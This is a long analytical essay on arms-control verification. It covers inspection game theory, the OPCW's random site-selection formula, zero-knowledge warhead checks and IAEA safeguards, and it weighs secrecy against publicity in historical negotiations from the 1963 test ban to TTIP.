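A state that knows in advance which base inspectors will visit can clear it before they arrive. Supporters of selective disclosure therefore want governments to keep such details secret but publish the rules, including how inspectors choose sites. Their argument mostly concerns treaties already in operation, and the details must usually be kept from the party under inspection.

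*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) recounts how the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned mathematical studies of inspection in the early 1960s. The work that followed suggests that inspectors should publish more than a cautious official might expect, including the probability that they will visit any given site.

### The inspection game

*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation that it may have an interest in breaking. In the simplest version, the party gains g if it cheats undetected, loses c if inspectors catch it, and gains and loses nothing if it complies. Inspectors visit with probability p and always find a violation when they visit.

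Cheating is then worth (1 − p)g − pc on average. The party does at least as well by complying when this is zero or less, that is, when p is at least g/(g + c).

If g is 1 and c is 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 20 per cent. An inspector responsible for 50 sites can reach it by visiting ten chosen at random. If a visit would uncover a violation only half the time, the inspector needs to visit 20.

Avenhaus derived the same threshold for agreements such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some officials dislike such models because they include the possibility that a state will break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replied that nobody can show compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would get by cheating.

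Avenhaus also applied the model to ticket inspections in Munich, where the inspection rate needed to deter fare dodging is the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of 2 and a fine of 40, inspectors would have to check one passenger in twenty. The city's actual figures roughly fitted the formula, but in 1997 its treasurer complained that fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suggested that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. A passenger gains little from knowing the general rate of checks, but one who spots an inspector on the platform knows to buy a ticket that day.

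### Why an inspector should announce the odds

Suppose an inspector loses 1 point for making a visit. The inspector loses another 2 points for catching a violation, because someone has still broken the treaty, and 12 points for a violation that goes unnoticed.

| Cost to the inspector | The party complies | The party cheats |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector visits | 1 | 3 |
| The inspector stays away | 0 | 12 |

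An inspector that makes no announcement and expects the party to comply can save a point by not visiting. The party can work this out, so it cheats. But an inspector that expects cheating will always visit, and then the party is better off complying. The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable. With g at 1 and c at 4, the inspector visits 20 per cent of the time and the party cheats 10 per cent of the time. The inspector loses 1.2 points on average whether it visits or not.

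Now suppose the inspector announces a 20 per cent chance of a visit and commits to it. The party no longer gains by cheating, so it complies, and the inspector's average loss falls to 0.2. The inspector visits as often as before, but it can no longer skip a visit when it expects the party to comply. At exactly 20 per cent the party is indifferent between cheating and complying, so a careful inspector would announce a slightly higher chance.

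The idea goes back to *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966). Maschler noticed that the inspector can announce its odds, while the other party has promised to comply and so cannot openly threaten to cheat. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves the result for a wider class of games, including ones in which a party can cheat several times. The announcement has to be credible, and von Stengel imagines the inspector using a roulette wheel or another device whose odds can be verified. States will eventually notice if an agency promises to visit 20 per cent of sites but has the staff for only 5 per cent.

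False alarms, like costs, tempt inspectors not to inspect. An inspector who is confident that a state is complying expects any alarm to be false, so it would rather not check. In Avenhaus's version, the inspector solves this by always checking and announcing in advance what rate of false alarms it will accept, which also fixes how many real violations it will miss. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extended the idea to inspections spread over time and found that, under reasonable assumptions, a party that knows the procedures will comply. These results support publishing a test's overall error rates, but they do not require an inspector to explain how to fool the test.

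Publishing the inspection schedule would destroy the deterrent effect. If the inspector names the ten sites it will visit, the chance of inspection is 100 per cent at those sites and zero at the other 40.

A party can also learn part of a schedule by counting visits. If a treaty allows one inspection in three months and the inspectors come in January, the party knows there will be no inspections in February or March. In von Stengel's model, announced odds keep a party honest only while some inspections remain, so the best plan tends to schedule the visit late in the period. If the penalty for getting caught is four times the reward for cheating, the inspection should have a one-in-seven chance of falling in January, the same chance for February, and a five-in-seven chance for March.

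### Too few inspectors

With only five inspections for 50 sites, the chance of a visit falls to 10 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the model predicts cheating at every site. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) studies this kind of problem through the example of police trying to deter speeding. If there are too few officers to deter drivers everywhere, it can be better to announce which roads they will patrol.

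In the 50-site example, the inspector would name 25 sites and choose its five visits from that list. Each named site's risk of inspection would go back up to 20 per cent, so those sites would comply, but the inspector would leave the other 25 uninspected.

| Inspections | What the inspector announces | Risk at each site | Sites that comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A random draw from all 50 | 20% | 50 |
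| 10 | The ten sites it will visit | 100% at ten, 0% at the rest | 10 |
| 5 | A random draw from all 50 | 10% | None |
| 5 | A random draw from 25 named sites | 20% at 25, 0% at the rest | 25 |
| 5 | The five sites it will visit | 100% at five, 0% at the rest | 5 |

This works only if the inspector names the 25 sites. If the inspector concentrated on them in secret, every site would still estimate its risk at 10 per cent, so the inspector would catch five cheats without deterring anyone.

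The calculation assumes that all the sites have the same g and c, that their operators believe the announcement, and that each operator decides separately whether to cheat. The last assumption is reasonable for motorists but often fails in arms control. If one government runs all 50 sites, it can move the forbidden work to one of the 25 that the inspector has given up on. Announcing a list makes more sense when many independent companies own the sites, or when the work needs a plant that takes years to build.

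Lazear's analysis was mainly about school exams. He concluded that teachers should announce exactly what a test will cover when students find learning hard, and be vaguer with stronger students. The same choice about how much to reveal arises with held-out tests for AI models.

### How the OPCW picks chemical plants

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, has published a complete method for selecting inspection sites at random. It applies to "other chemical production facilities", plants whose products are not on the treaty's lists of dangerous chemicals but which might be able to make such chemicals. The convention requires the OPCW to choose among these plants at random, using weights that the treaty names. OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) sets out the formulas.

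Each site receives a score for its relevance to the treaty:

score = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

N is the number of relevant plants on the site. M depends on output and is highest for medium-sized producers. G depends on the type of product. P is 7 if any plant makes chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, and 1 otherwise. A is 1 for a site with no inspection in the past ten years and lower for one inspected more recently. A site with four plants, medium output, the most sensitive type of product and a phosphorus plant would score 8 × 3 × 7 × 7, or 1,176, while a small site with one ordinary plant would score 1.

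The OPCW first sets aside some visits for sites it has already inspected. It then divides each country's uninspected sites into thirds by score. It draws the sites for 85 per cent of the remaining visits from the top thirds, 10 per cent from the middle and 5 per cent from the bottom. This is a milder version of Lazear's approach, because it concentrates inspections without telling any operator that its site is safe from them. It also fits Avenhaus's finding that inspectors should put the most effort where cheaters would gain the most.

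The OPCW does not publish the result of the draw in advance. According to *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015), staff run simulations, correct errors and freeze the data. The Director-General then runs the selection program and passes the list to the inspection planners. The American authorities receive 120 hours' notice before a team reaches one of these plants (US Code of Federal Regulations, *Notification, Duration and Frequency of Inspections*, 2021). A company can work out its own score years ahead but learns of a visit only a few days before it happens.

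For 2015 the OPCW had 169 inspections for 4,278 sites, enough to cover about 4 per cent of them. If every site had faced the same odds, the simple formula would predict compliance only where the loss from getting caught was at least 24 times the gain from cheating. The loss may be that large for a government caught making nerve gas. But the estimate also assumes that inspectors would notice the violation when they arrived.

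A site's odds of being selected for inspection vary a good deal between countries. Half of the weighting depends on geography, and a country receives one point plus half the square root of the number of its sites in the pool. A country with 100 sites gets 6 points and a country with four gets 2, so on this half of the formula a site in the smaller country is about eight times as likely to be selected. The treaty also caps annual visits to a country at 20, or at three plus 5 per cent of its sites if that is lower. Inspectors can therefore visit no more than 2 per cent of the sites in a country with 1,000 sites in a year.

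Publication has also exposed weaknesses in the method. OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) found that highly relevant sites made up 22 per cent of those open to inspection but 40 per cent of those in the 2022 plan, so the three pools were shifting inspections towards more relevant sites. Within each pool, however, the score made little difference. In the top pool, sites with scores below 10 made up 14 per cent of those available and 25 per cent of those chosen. The geographical points are probably one reason, because the top third of a small country's sites can include some of little importance.

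States have argued for years about how the OPCW chooses sites to inspect (Sengupta, 2018). Until 2007, it gave every country the same chance of selection and then picked a site within the chosen country. The treaty also says that member states' proposals should count in the weighting, but the members have never agreed how, so the current method is officially still temporary.

Some states have objected to the method because inspectors returned to the same plants too soon. The method already cuts a site's score to a tenth the year after a visit, and in 2019 the OPCW made quick repeat visits even rarer. This is fairer to companies but weakens deterrence, because a plant that has just been inspected can expect not to be inspected again for a while. Some visits are set aside for repeat inspections (20 per cent of the total in 2015), so the plant still faces some risk of an early return.

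### Measuring a warhead without revealing its design

New START's inspectors could show that an object was not nuclear. Confirming that an object is a warhead is harder, because a detailed measurement would reveal how its owner built it. The host therefore has to hide the measurement data from the inspector.

*Transparency in Nuclear Warheads and Materials* (Zarimpas, 2003) collects research on this problem from the United States, Russia and elsewhere. One answer is an information barrier, a unit that sits between a radiation detector and its display. The detector takes a full measurement, a processor compares it with agreed criteria, and the display shows only whether the object has passed. The criteria can be attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or a template recorded from a known warhead. Under the Trilateral Initiative, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic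 Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on an attribute system for secret forms of plutonium.

Both sides have to trust the equipment. The host worries that it might leak the measurement, and the inspector worries that someone has rigged it to show a pass. They can reduce both fears by agreeing on an open design and building several copies. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes another apart. But once a machine has processed secret data, the host will not want the inspector to examine it, so neither side can fully check the machine that took the measurement.

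In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. They borrowed from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

They illustrated it with marbles. Alice has two cups and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. Suppose each holds 30. She secretly puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets, and Bob decides which cup to pour into which bucket. He then counts 100 in each bucket. Alice would have chosen the starting amount to make the total 100 whatever the cups held, so the count doesn't reveal their number. If one cup held only 25, Alice could put 75 in one bucket, but she would have to guess which bucket Bob would choose for that cup. Her chance of escaping detection is one in two for a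 single round and one in 32 for five rounds in a row.

In the warhead version, the host first loads sets of detectors with counts that should bring every total to the same agreed number. The inspector randomly assigns the sets to a reference warhead and the object under test, then sends neutrons through both. The result is blank apart from random noise if the objects match, but a mismatch produces a pattern that may give away part of the design a cheating host wanted to hide. The detectors record neutrons as bubbles, so they need no electronics that either side could rig.

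The method shows only that two objects match. The inspector still needs to be confident that the reference warhead is genuine, and choosing one at random from a missile on active duty might provide that confidence. The method also cannot find a warhead that the host has not declared. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) sees a need for comparable privacy-preserving checks on AI chips.

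### Criteria that inspected states may not see

The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them, and it publishes its detection goals. The agency's Safeguards Glossary defines a "significant quantity" as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. This is roughly the amount at which the agency cannot rule out the possibility of a bomb. The usual goal is to detect the diversion of that much plutonium within a month if it has been separated, or within three months if it is still in spent fuel. States therefore know how much missing material inspectors aim to detect and how quickly, but the agency keeps its detailed inspection plans confidential, including the dates of unannounced visits.

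These goals worked best for material that states had declared. Random visits to listed sites cannot deter a state from cheating at other sites. Baker recounts that the older inspection system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, and that Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections.

The agency later developed what it calls the state-level concept, in which it considers everything it knows about a country's nuclear activities together and designs inspections to suit that country. This helps it look for hidden programmes. But unlike the plutonium goal, which is the same for every country, a tailored plan depends on judgements that the country's government may not be able to see or challenge.

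According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), governments had trouble following the change, partly because the agency kept renaming it. They wanted to know which states it would cover and whether the agency could check all the information it would need. From 2012, Russia pressed these concerns at the agency's Board of Governors meetings and asked in particular about information from third parties. The fear was that a rival's intelligence service could steer inspectors towards a country that would never learn why they had come.

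The agency replied in reports to its Board in 2013 and 2014 that the concept gave it no new legal rights, placed no new obligations on states and would apply to every country with a safeguards agreement. Differences in treatment would depend on six objective factors, including the country's nuclear facilities, its type of agreement and its cooperation with inspectors. The agency also promised to consult states as it developed their plans, but kept its detailed evaluation of each country confidential.

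Russia did not accept this answer. In 2025 its Permanent Mission to the United Nations said that Russia still expected a report "clearly stating all the parameters of the reform". In 2026 the mission said the tailored plans were "merely an experiment" until the Board had received such a report and made a decision.

Russia has political reasons to make this complaint, and as a recognised nuclear power it hosts few IAEA inspections. But people on both sides have acknowledged difficulties with the concept. Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues wrote in *IAEA Safeguards*, a paper from a dialogue between Russian and American experts, that the concept had created challenges for the agency in reaching its conclusions, including in how it makes decisions and evaluates its own effectiveness.

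Russia's request is also compatible with selective disclosure, since Russia asks for the parameters and procedures, not the date of the next visit. The OPCW's formula reveals more than a list of six unweighted factors, because a government can use it to estimate how many inspections to expect. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) proposed using game theory to divide inspections among states by a formal rule, in keeping with the Non-Proliferation Treaty's original emphasis on objectivity. However, a formula is easier to write for declared plants than for the scattered clues that might point to a secret one.

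Avenhaus's model suggests that mistrust of the criteria can itself weaken deterrence. If a state gains 1 point from undetected cheating and loses 4 if caught, it complies when the chance of detection is at least 20 per cent. If it also expects a one-in-four chance of being falsely accused when it complies, and would lose 2 points from a false accusation, compliance carries an expected loss of half a point. The inspector then needs a 30 per cent chance of detection to keep the state compliant.

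## Does publicity make agreement harder to reach?

Four arms negotiations and one trade negotiation offer some evidence on whether publicity makes it harder for governments to compromise. None was completely open or completely closed, so it matters which parts outsiders could see.

| Talks | What outsiders could see | Result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1962–63 | Each side's inspection quota | A ban that left out underground tests | The two sides never agreed on a quota |
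| SALT I, 1971–72 | Leaks from the official talks, but not the private channel | Limits on missile defences and a freeze on many offensive missiles | Negotiators were still arguing over submarine missiles during the final summit |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1982 | Each government's official position, but not the private formula | No agreement until 1987 | Both capitals rejected the formula |
| Iran's nuclear programme, 2015 | Two differing summaries of a framework | A full agreement three months later | A public dispute over when sanctions would end |
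| EU–US trade, 2013–16 | The EU's proposals, but not the American ones | No agreement | Opposition in Europe, then a change of government in Washington |

### Three inspections or seven

By the autumn of 1962 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had spent four years negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. Burr and Montford (2003) write in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that the United States usually asked for 20 visits a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union usually offered three, and in late 1961 it withdrew even that offer.

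The dispute over the number of inspections began with a private misunderstanding. On 30 October 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean told Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, that Washington had in mind a "small number" of inspections. A week later Dean explained that this meant eight to ten, but the Soviet side later insisted that he had suggested two to four. According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, Khrushchev believed this and persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three. He then offered that number to Kennedy and felt betrayed by the response. Kennedy replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten, which was already a large cut from the earlier demand for 12 to 20.

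Even the American accounts of these meetings differ. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean (1963) recalled Kuznetsov reading out an offer of two or three inspections by invitation at their November meeting. Within a week, the chief US negotiator, William Foster, told the Geneva disarmament conference that the Soviet position at that meeting had still excluded inspections. He also conceded that there might have been a misunderstanding, according to *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 1*, a cable published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Mayhew and colleagues advise negotiators working in different languages to use precise terms and keep accurate records. An agreed note of what "small" meant might have prevented the quarrel.

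Publicity could still have made the misunderstanding harder to repair. Kennedy's letter came out on 20 January 1963, in the middle of ten private meetings between American and Soviet envoys. The envoys had made some technical progress by exchanging lists of seismic stations and measurements of background noise. On 31 January the Soviet side ended the meetings and moved the talks to the 18-nation conference in Geneva. An American briefing paper quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* called this a tactic to get other countries to press Washington for concessions.

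In February Foster privately offered Kuznetsov seven inspections, before even America's allies knew the figure. The number soon reached the newspapers. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* (1963), Senator Hubert Humphrey complained that the press had printed only the drop from eight or ten inspections to seven. The new proposal was stricter in other ways. It would give Americans more control over which tremors to inspect and who went on the inspections, and it would cover small explosions that an earlier proposal had left to a temporary moratorium.

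Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, gave the senators figures for an average year. Of about 170 tremors in the Soviet Union, his staff considered 30 to 40 especially suspicious, but only about ten were strong enough to qualify for inspection under the earlier proposal. The United States was now asking for fewer visits, but it could choose from about 30 more of the most suspicious tremors. Anyone who knew only the quota would have thought Washington had simply made a concession. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the senators that even a hundred inspections would provide no assurance if the two sides arranged them badly, and complained that Moscow would not set the number aside to discuss the arrangements.

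Supporters of openness can also cite this episode, because the public knew the quota but not the reasons for it. Humphrey asked how people could judge the detection system if officials kept refusing to describe it. Rusk replied that the system was better than he could explain in public, and that he couldn't say more partly because it depended on help from other countries.

In private, American officials were more flexible. On 6 February, Foster told CIA director John McCone that six inspections would be acceptable, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963) contains McCone's notes of a White House meeting twelve days later. In them, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara says that six, or eight to ten, would be enough to deter a significant test. Llewellyn Thompson, a specialist on the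 Soviet Union, says that Moscow would never accept more than five, and Rusk does not want to reopen the numbers. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy would have considered six or even five if the two sides could agree on inspection procedures.

Officially, however, the United States kept to seven inspections. According to a history by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Foster directed, a British and American memorandum of 1 April proposed seven inspections and seven automatic seismic stations. Later that month, the press report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, held in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive, said that the two countries' ambassadors had offered Khrushchev about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. The State Department denied that the ambassadors had discussed numbers.

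The theory of audience costs would predict the gap between the public figure of seven and the private figure of five or six. But even five was more than Khrushchev had offered, and he had made his commitment to his own colleagues, so closing the talks to journalists would not have released him from it.

There are also good explanations that do not depend on publicity. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff believed the country needed to keep testing, and their opposition could have defeated a full ban in the Senate. McCone thought the Soviet Union could run a useful series of underground tests undetected. Foster himself estimated that an explosion of 10 to 20 kilotons might escape detection in tuff, a soft volcanic rock, although the limit in granite was one kiloton. On the Soviet side, Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. Daley (2026)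 argues in *Proving the Negative* that both quotas were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that opponents of a ban could use the possibility of hidden tests to demand ever more assurance. A quota settled in secret would have faced the same opponents at ratification.

Private diplomacy did help the leaders get past the quarrel. The American editor Norman Cousins carried messages between them, and in April Khrushchev told him that he accepted Kennedy's explanation that there had been an honest misunderstanding. Secret letters then prepared the way for talks in Moscow. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed banning tests everywhere except underground, which the Arms Control Association notes would avoid the inspection problem. The negotiators finished within the month, but they left out the inspection clause on which the earlier talks had failed.

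### Kissinger's private channel

The talks that produced SALT I were closed to the public, and President Nixon also hid part of them from his own negotiators. By early 1971 the talks were deadlocked because Moscow wanted to limit only missile defences, while Washington wanted to limit offensive missiles too. Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, took up the problem with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Nixon and Kissinger did not tell senior national security officials, according to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Nixon and Arms Control*. On 20 May the two governments announced a compromise in which they would concentrate on missile defences but also negotiate some limits on offensive weapons.

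The secrecy had nearly caused trouble nine days earlier, when Gerard Smith, the chief US negotiator, met his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, in Vienna. Semenov began to accept the main lines of a proposal that Kissinger had made to Dobrynin, which Smith knew nothing about. Kissinger complained to Dobrynin that "our channel is not working properly", according to another Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Once Smith learned of the deal, he worried about the allies, who had not known either. In his *Memorandum of Conversation*, he suggested warning the British and Japanese governments and predicted that NATO's council would dislike the procedure.

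The compromise also left most of the details for later. The Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff* notes that the compromise did not settle how many missile defences each side could have or which offensive weapons the limits would cover, and describes a "new impasse" that lasted until April 1972.

Missiles on submarines were a particular problem. The emerging deal would let the Soviet Union build up to 62 modern submarines, but beyond a certain baseline it would have to retire older launchers to make room for new ones. On 17 May 1972, five days before Nixon arrived in Moscow, Dobrynin gave Kissinger Moscow's latest instructions to its delegation, which set the baseline at 48 submarines. Kissinger (1972) passed them on to Smith. Four days later, in a *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1972), Kissinger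 told Smith that the true number was 41 to 43 and that Congress would expect the Soviet Union to retire some older submarines.

The Soviet Union would have to retire older launchers to make room for the last 14 of its 62 submarines if the baseline was 48, and for the last 20 if it was 42. The two sides were still disputing this counting rule on the eve of the summit. During the summit, Smith (1972) sent Kissinger a set of conditions for submarines and warned that it would be harder to turn them into wording that anyone could explain logically. The final protocol set the Soviet baseline at 740 launchers instead of a number of submarines.

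The State Department's historians found that the exchanges between Smith and Kissinger often showed "miscommunication, if not outright misunderstanding" (Office of the Historian). A US government study of past summits, now at the Reagan Library, described the Moscow result as a substantial achievement marred by considerable confusion.

Kissinger, in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, defends the channel by listing what it produced in 1971, including the SALT compromise, an agreement on access to Berlin and plans for a summit. But if Moscow wanted a Berlin settlement and a summit, it had reasons to compromise on missiles whoever was negotiating. Nixon also needed a deal, because Congress had doubts about funding his missile defences. The two governments might therefore have reached the same compromise through Smith and Semenov, though perhaps more slowly.

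The confusion over submarines is easier to connect to the secrecy, at least in part, because Kissinger had kept the specialists who would have to write the rules out of the talks that shaped them. The usual arguments for confidential talks do not require this, since a government can keep its offers from journalists and foreign legislatures and still tell its own chief negotiator.

### A private formula and two public summaries

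A compromise on intermediate-range missiles in Europe also failed, despite being negotiated in secret. The United States planned to deploy new missiles there in 1983 to match Soviet SS-20s, and President Reagan had publicly offered to cancel them if Moscow scrapped all its missiles of this kind. During a walk in the Jura mountains near Geneva on 16 July 1982, the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a formula that neither government had authorised. Each side would have 75 missile launchers in Europe, the Soviet Union would freeze its SS-20s in Asia at 90, and the United States would give up its planned Pershing II, a fast ballistic missile.

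Pentagon officials objected that Moscow would keep fast ballistic missiles while the United States would have only slow cruise missiles. Reagan sided with them, and Moscow also rejected the formula. The press did not learn the details until early 1983, so publication cannot explain why both governments had rejected it. Reagan's public offer may have made him less willing to settle for a partial cut, but he also had military reasons to keep the Pershing II. Soviet leaders could hope that protests in Western Europe would stop the American deployment without a Soviet concession.

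Meeting in private let Nitze and Kvitsinsky explore a compromise that neither could have proposed in public, but it also let them go far beyond what their governments would accept. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, an outcome closer to Reagan's public offer than to the private formula.

The Iran talks of 2015 survived far more publicity. On 2 April, in Lausanne, Iran and six world powers announced the framework of a nuclear agreement in a short joint statement, but issued no detailed common text. The American and Iranian governments then published their own summaries, which differed on when sanctions would end. The American government said that relief would come after international inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the main steps required of it. The Iranian government suggested that sanctions would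 end as soon as the agreement took effect.

Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, criticised the American summary on Twitter within hours. A week later Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that sanctions had to end on the day of the agreement and ruled out inspections of military sites. The parties still completed the agreement on 14 July, although public demands like these should make compromise harder. They tied the main sanctions relief to a single "Implementation Day", which would come once inspectors had confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps. This gave the United States verification before relief and let Iran say that the most important sanctions had ended together.

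Timing is one difference from the test-ban talks. The American summary said 5,060 of Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, could keep operating for ten years, and the July agreement used the same figure. The negotiators had settled that number in private before anyone published it. In 1963, Kennedy and Khrushchev were publicly committed to numbers they had never agreed on. Publication may therefore do less harm once the parties have agreed on the main figures, even if they are still arguing over how to carry out the deal.

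But the Iran talks had other advantages. Sanctions had badly hurt Iran's economy, and American and Iranian officials had met secretly in Oman to prepare for the main negotiations. President Obama also needed less support in Congress than Kennedy would have needed for a full test ban. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, but under a law passed in May 2015, Obama could veto any resolution against the Iran agreement and needed only a third of one chamber to uphold the veto. Some details of the inspections also remained unpublished.

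### The EU publishes its proposals

The European Union came closer to what supporters of openness want in its negotiations with the United States over the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), which began in 2013. In January 2015 the European Commission, which negotiates for the EU, began publishing the legal texts it had proposed. The United States kept its own proposals confidential, and neither side published the joint drafts. The talks stopped in late 2016 without an agreement.

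It is hard to blame openness for the outcome, because many Europeans had turned against the talks before the Commission published its proposals. They particularly disliked a plan to let foreign investors sue governments before private arbitrators, and a public consultation on it in 2014 drew nearly 150,000 replies. The Commission published its proposals partly to answer complaints about secrecy. The two sides also disagreed about farm products and access to government contracts, and then Donald Trump, who opposed such deals, won the American election.

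The evidence from other trade talks is mixed. The EU and Canada kept their draft agreement confidential until they finished negotiating in 2014, although parts of it leaked. The parliament of Wallonia, a region of Belgium, then nearly stopped them from signing it in 2016. The EU later published its proposals in talks with New Zealand, and the resulting agreement took effect in 2024. So a party can publish its own proposals and still reach a deal, at least with a small and friendly partner.

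Trade talks are only partly comparable to arms control. The Commission published proposals it had already given the other side, not the concessions it was prepared to make. Publishing a tariff proposal also does not reveal the weaknesses of a country's satellites, as publishing verification rules could. Trade negotiators can leave out a difficult chapter and still have a useful agreement. It is harder to leave verification out of an arms treaty, although the test-ban negotiators did so by narrowing the ban.

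### Why the record cannot settle the question

Each of these outcomes has at least one plausible explanation besides publicity, and five cases are too few to separate the effect of publicity from other causes. More cases would help only if historians could find failed negotiations as easily as successful ones.

Suppose governments hold 20 secret negotiations and five succeed. They announce all five agreements, but only three of the 15 failures come to light. Historians will find eight secret negotiations and calculate a success rate of 63 per cent, when the true rate was 25 per cent. If four out of ten public negotiations succeed, secret talks will appear more successful than public ones when they were actually less successful. The walk in the woods is one of the failures that came to light, and nobody knows how many similar formulas remain in closed archives.

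The public record is biased because governments sometimes publish proposals that they expect the other side to reject. In SIPRI's 1985 study, Krass cited a count of past verification proposals, 22 from the United States and nine from the Soviet Union. Twenty of the American proposals and six of the Soviet ones included intrusive monitoring such as inspections. Krass warned against treating these figures as a measure of what each side really wanted. During SALT I, for example, Nixon told Smith to demand on-site inspections if Moscow proposed a ban on missiles with multiple warheads, although he must have known that Moscow would almost certainly refuse. The failure of such a proposal is not evidence that publicity prevents agreement, because the government that made it wanted it to fail.

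Governments also choose when to negotiate in secret. Nixon used the private channel when the official talks were stuck. If leaders usually do this, secret talks will include a large share of the hardest cases. Leaders may also go private when they already want an agreement and only need to work out the terms, which would make secrecy look more effective than it is. Researchers can avoid this problem in a laboratory by deciding which groups bargain in private, as Agranov and Tergiman did, but their participants did not have to defend a treaty before a senate.

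A more promising approach is to compare negotiations that are alike in most respects. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by Coe and Vaynman, compares two pairs of American–Soviet negotiations. The first pair is a failed 1964 proposal to freeze missile forces and SALT I. The second is the failed talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s and the 1987 treaty. The study was not designed to test the effect of publicity. It argues that states reject arms control when the monitoring needed to catch cheating would also expose them to attack, and that this explains why the first negotiation in each pair failed and the second succeeded.

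Their theory also fits the test-ban talks. Coe and Vaynman cite a secret 1963 American paper that concluded that Moscow's main worry about inspections was military, because foreigners on Soviet territory might find new targets for a nuclear strike. If so, Khrushchev would have had reason to resist a fourth inspection even if the number three had never been made public.

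## Does knowing the rules help a party cheat?

Critics of publication fear that detailed rules make it easier for a government planning to cheat to guess what the other side would notice. Coe and Vaynman used a formal model to study a related danger, that inspections reveal too much about the country that hosts them.

### When no level of inspection will do

In the model, state B can try to arm in secret, and state A can respond by attacking or by building up its own forces. Both would be better off with a deal in which B stays unarmed and A gives B better terms in their other disputes. But the deal has to meet two conditions.

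The transparency condition is that A must be likely enough to catch B cheating. Leaving out a discount for delay, it reads:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that A detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under punishment, k is what the programme costs, and S is the value the two sides would lose if the deal collapsed. If λ is 0.2, G is 4, k is 0.2 and S is 1, B complies only when τ is at least 0.5.

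The security condition is that A must not learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. Inspectors looking for banned missiles may also find the weak points of an air base, so the more B opens up, the better A would do in a war. Suppose deterring B from cheating requires at least a 0.5 chance of detecting a secret programme, but A would prefer war once inspections give it more than a 0.4 chance. No level of inspection then works, although both states would gain from a deal. If negotiators find a method that reveals less about B's other forces, A's limit might rise to 0.6, and they could agree on any chance of detection between 0.5 and 0.6.

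Without the security condition, the two states could always make a deal, however much B stood to gain by cheating. A could keep asking for better monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile, and B would have no reason to refuse.

Coe and Vaynman's starkest example is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. In captured recordings, Saddam Hussein and his officials discuss whether agreeing to inspections would endanger the regime. The office that hid the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and his palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors could hardly rule out hidden weapons without learning how to reach Saddam, at a time when the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. The United States took his resistance as a sign of guilt.

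During negotiations for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but dropped the idea when its officials realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in American weapons plants. The two sides settled on more limited visits. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

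It is hard to measure how dangerous an inspection would be, so Coe and Vaynman rely largely on what officials believed at the time. Those officials may have exaggerated the danger. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting the country.

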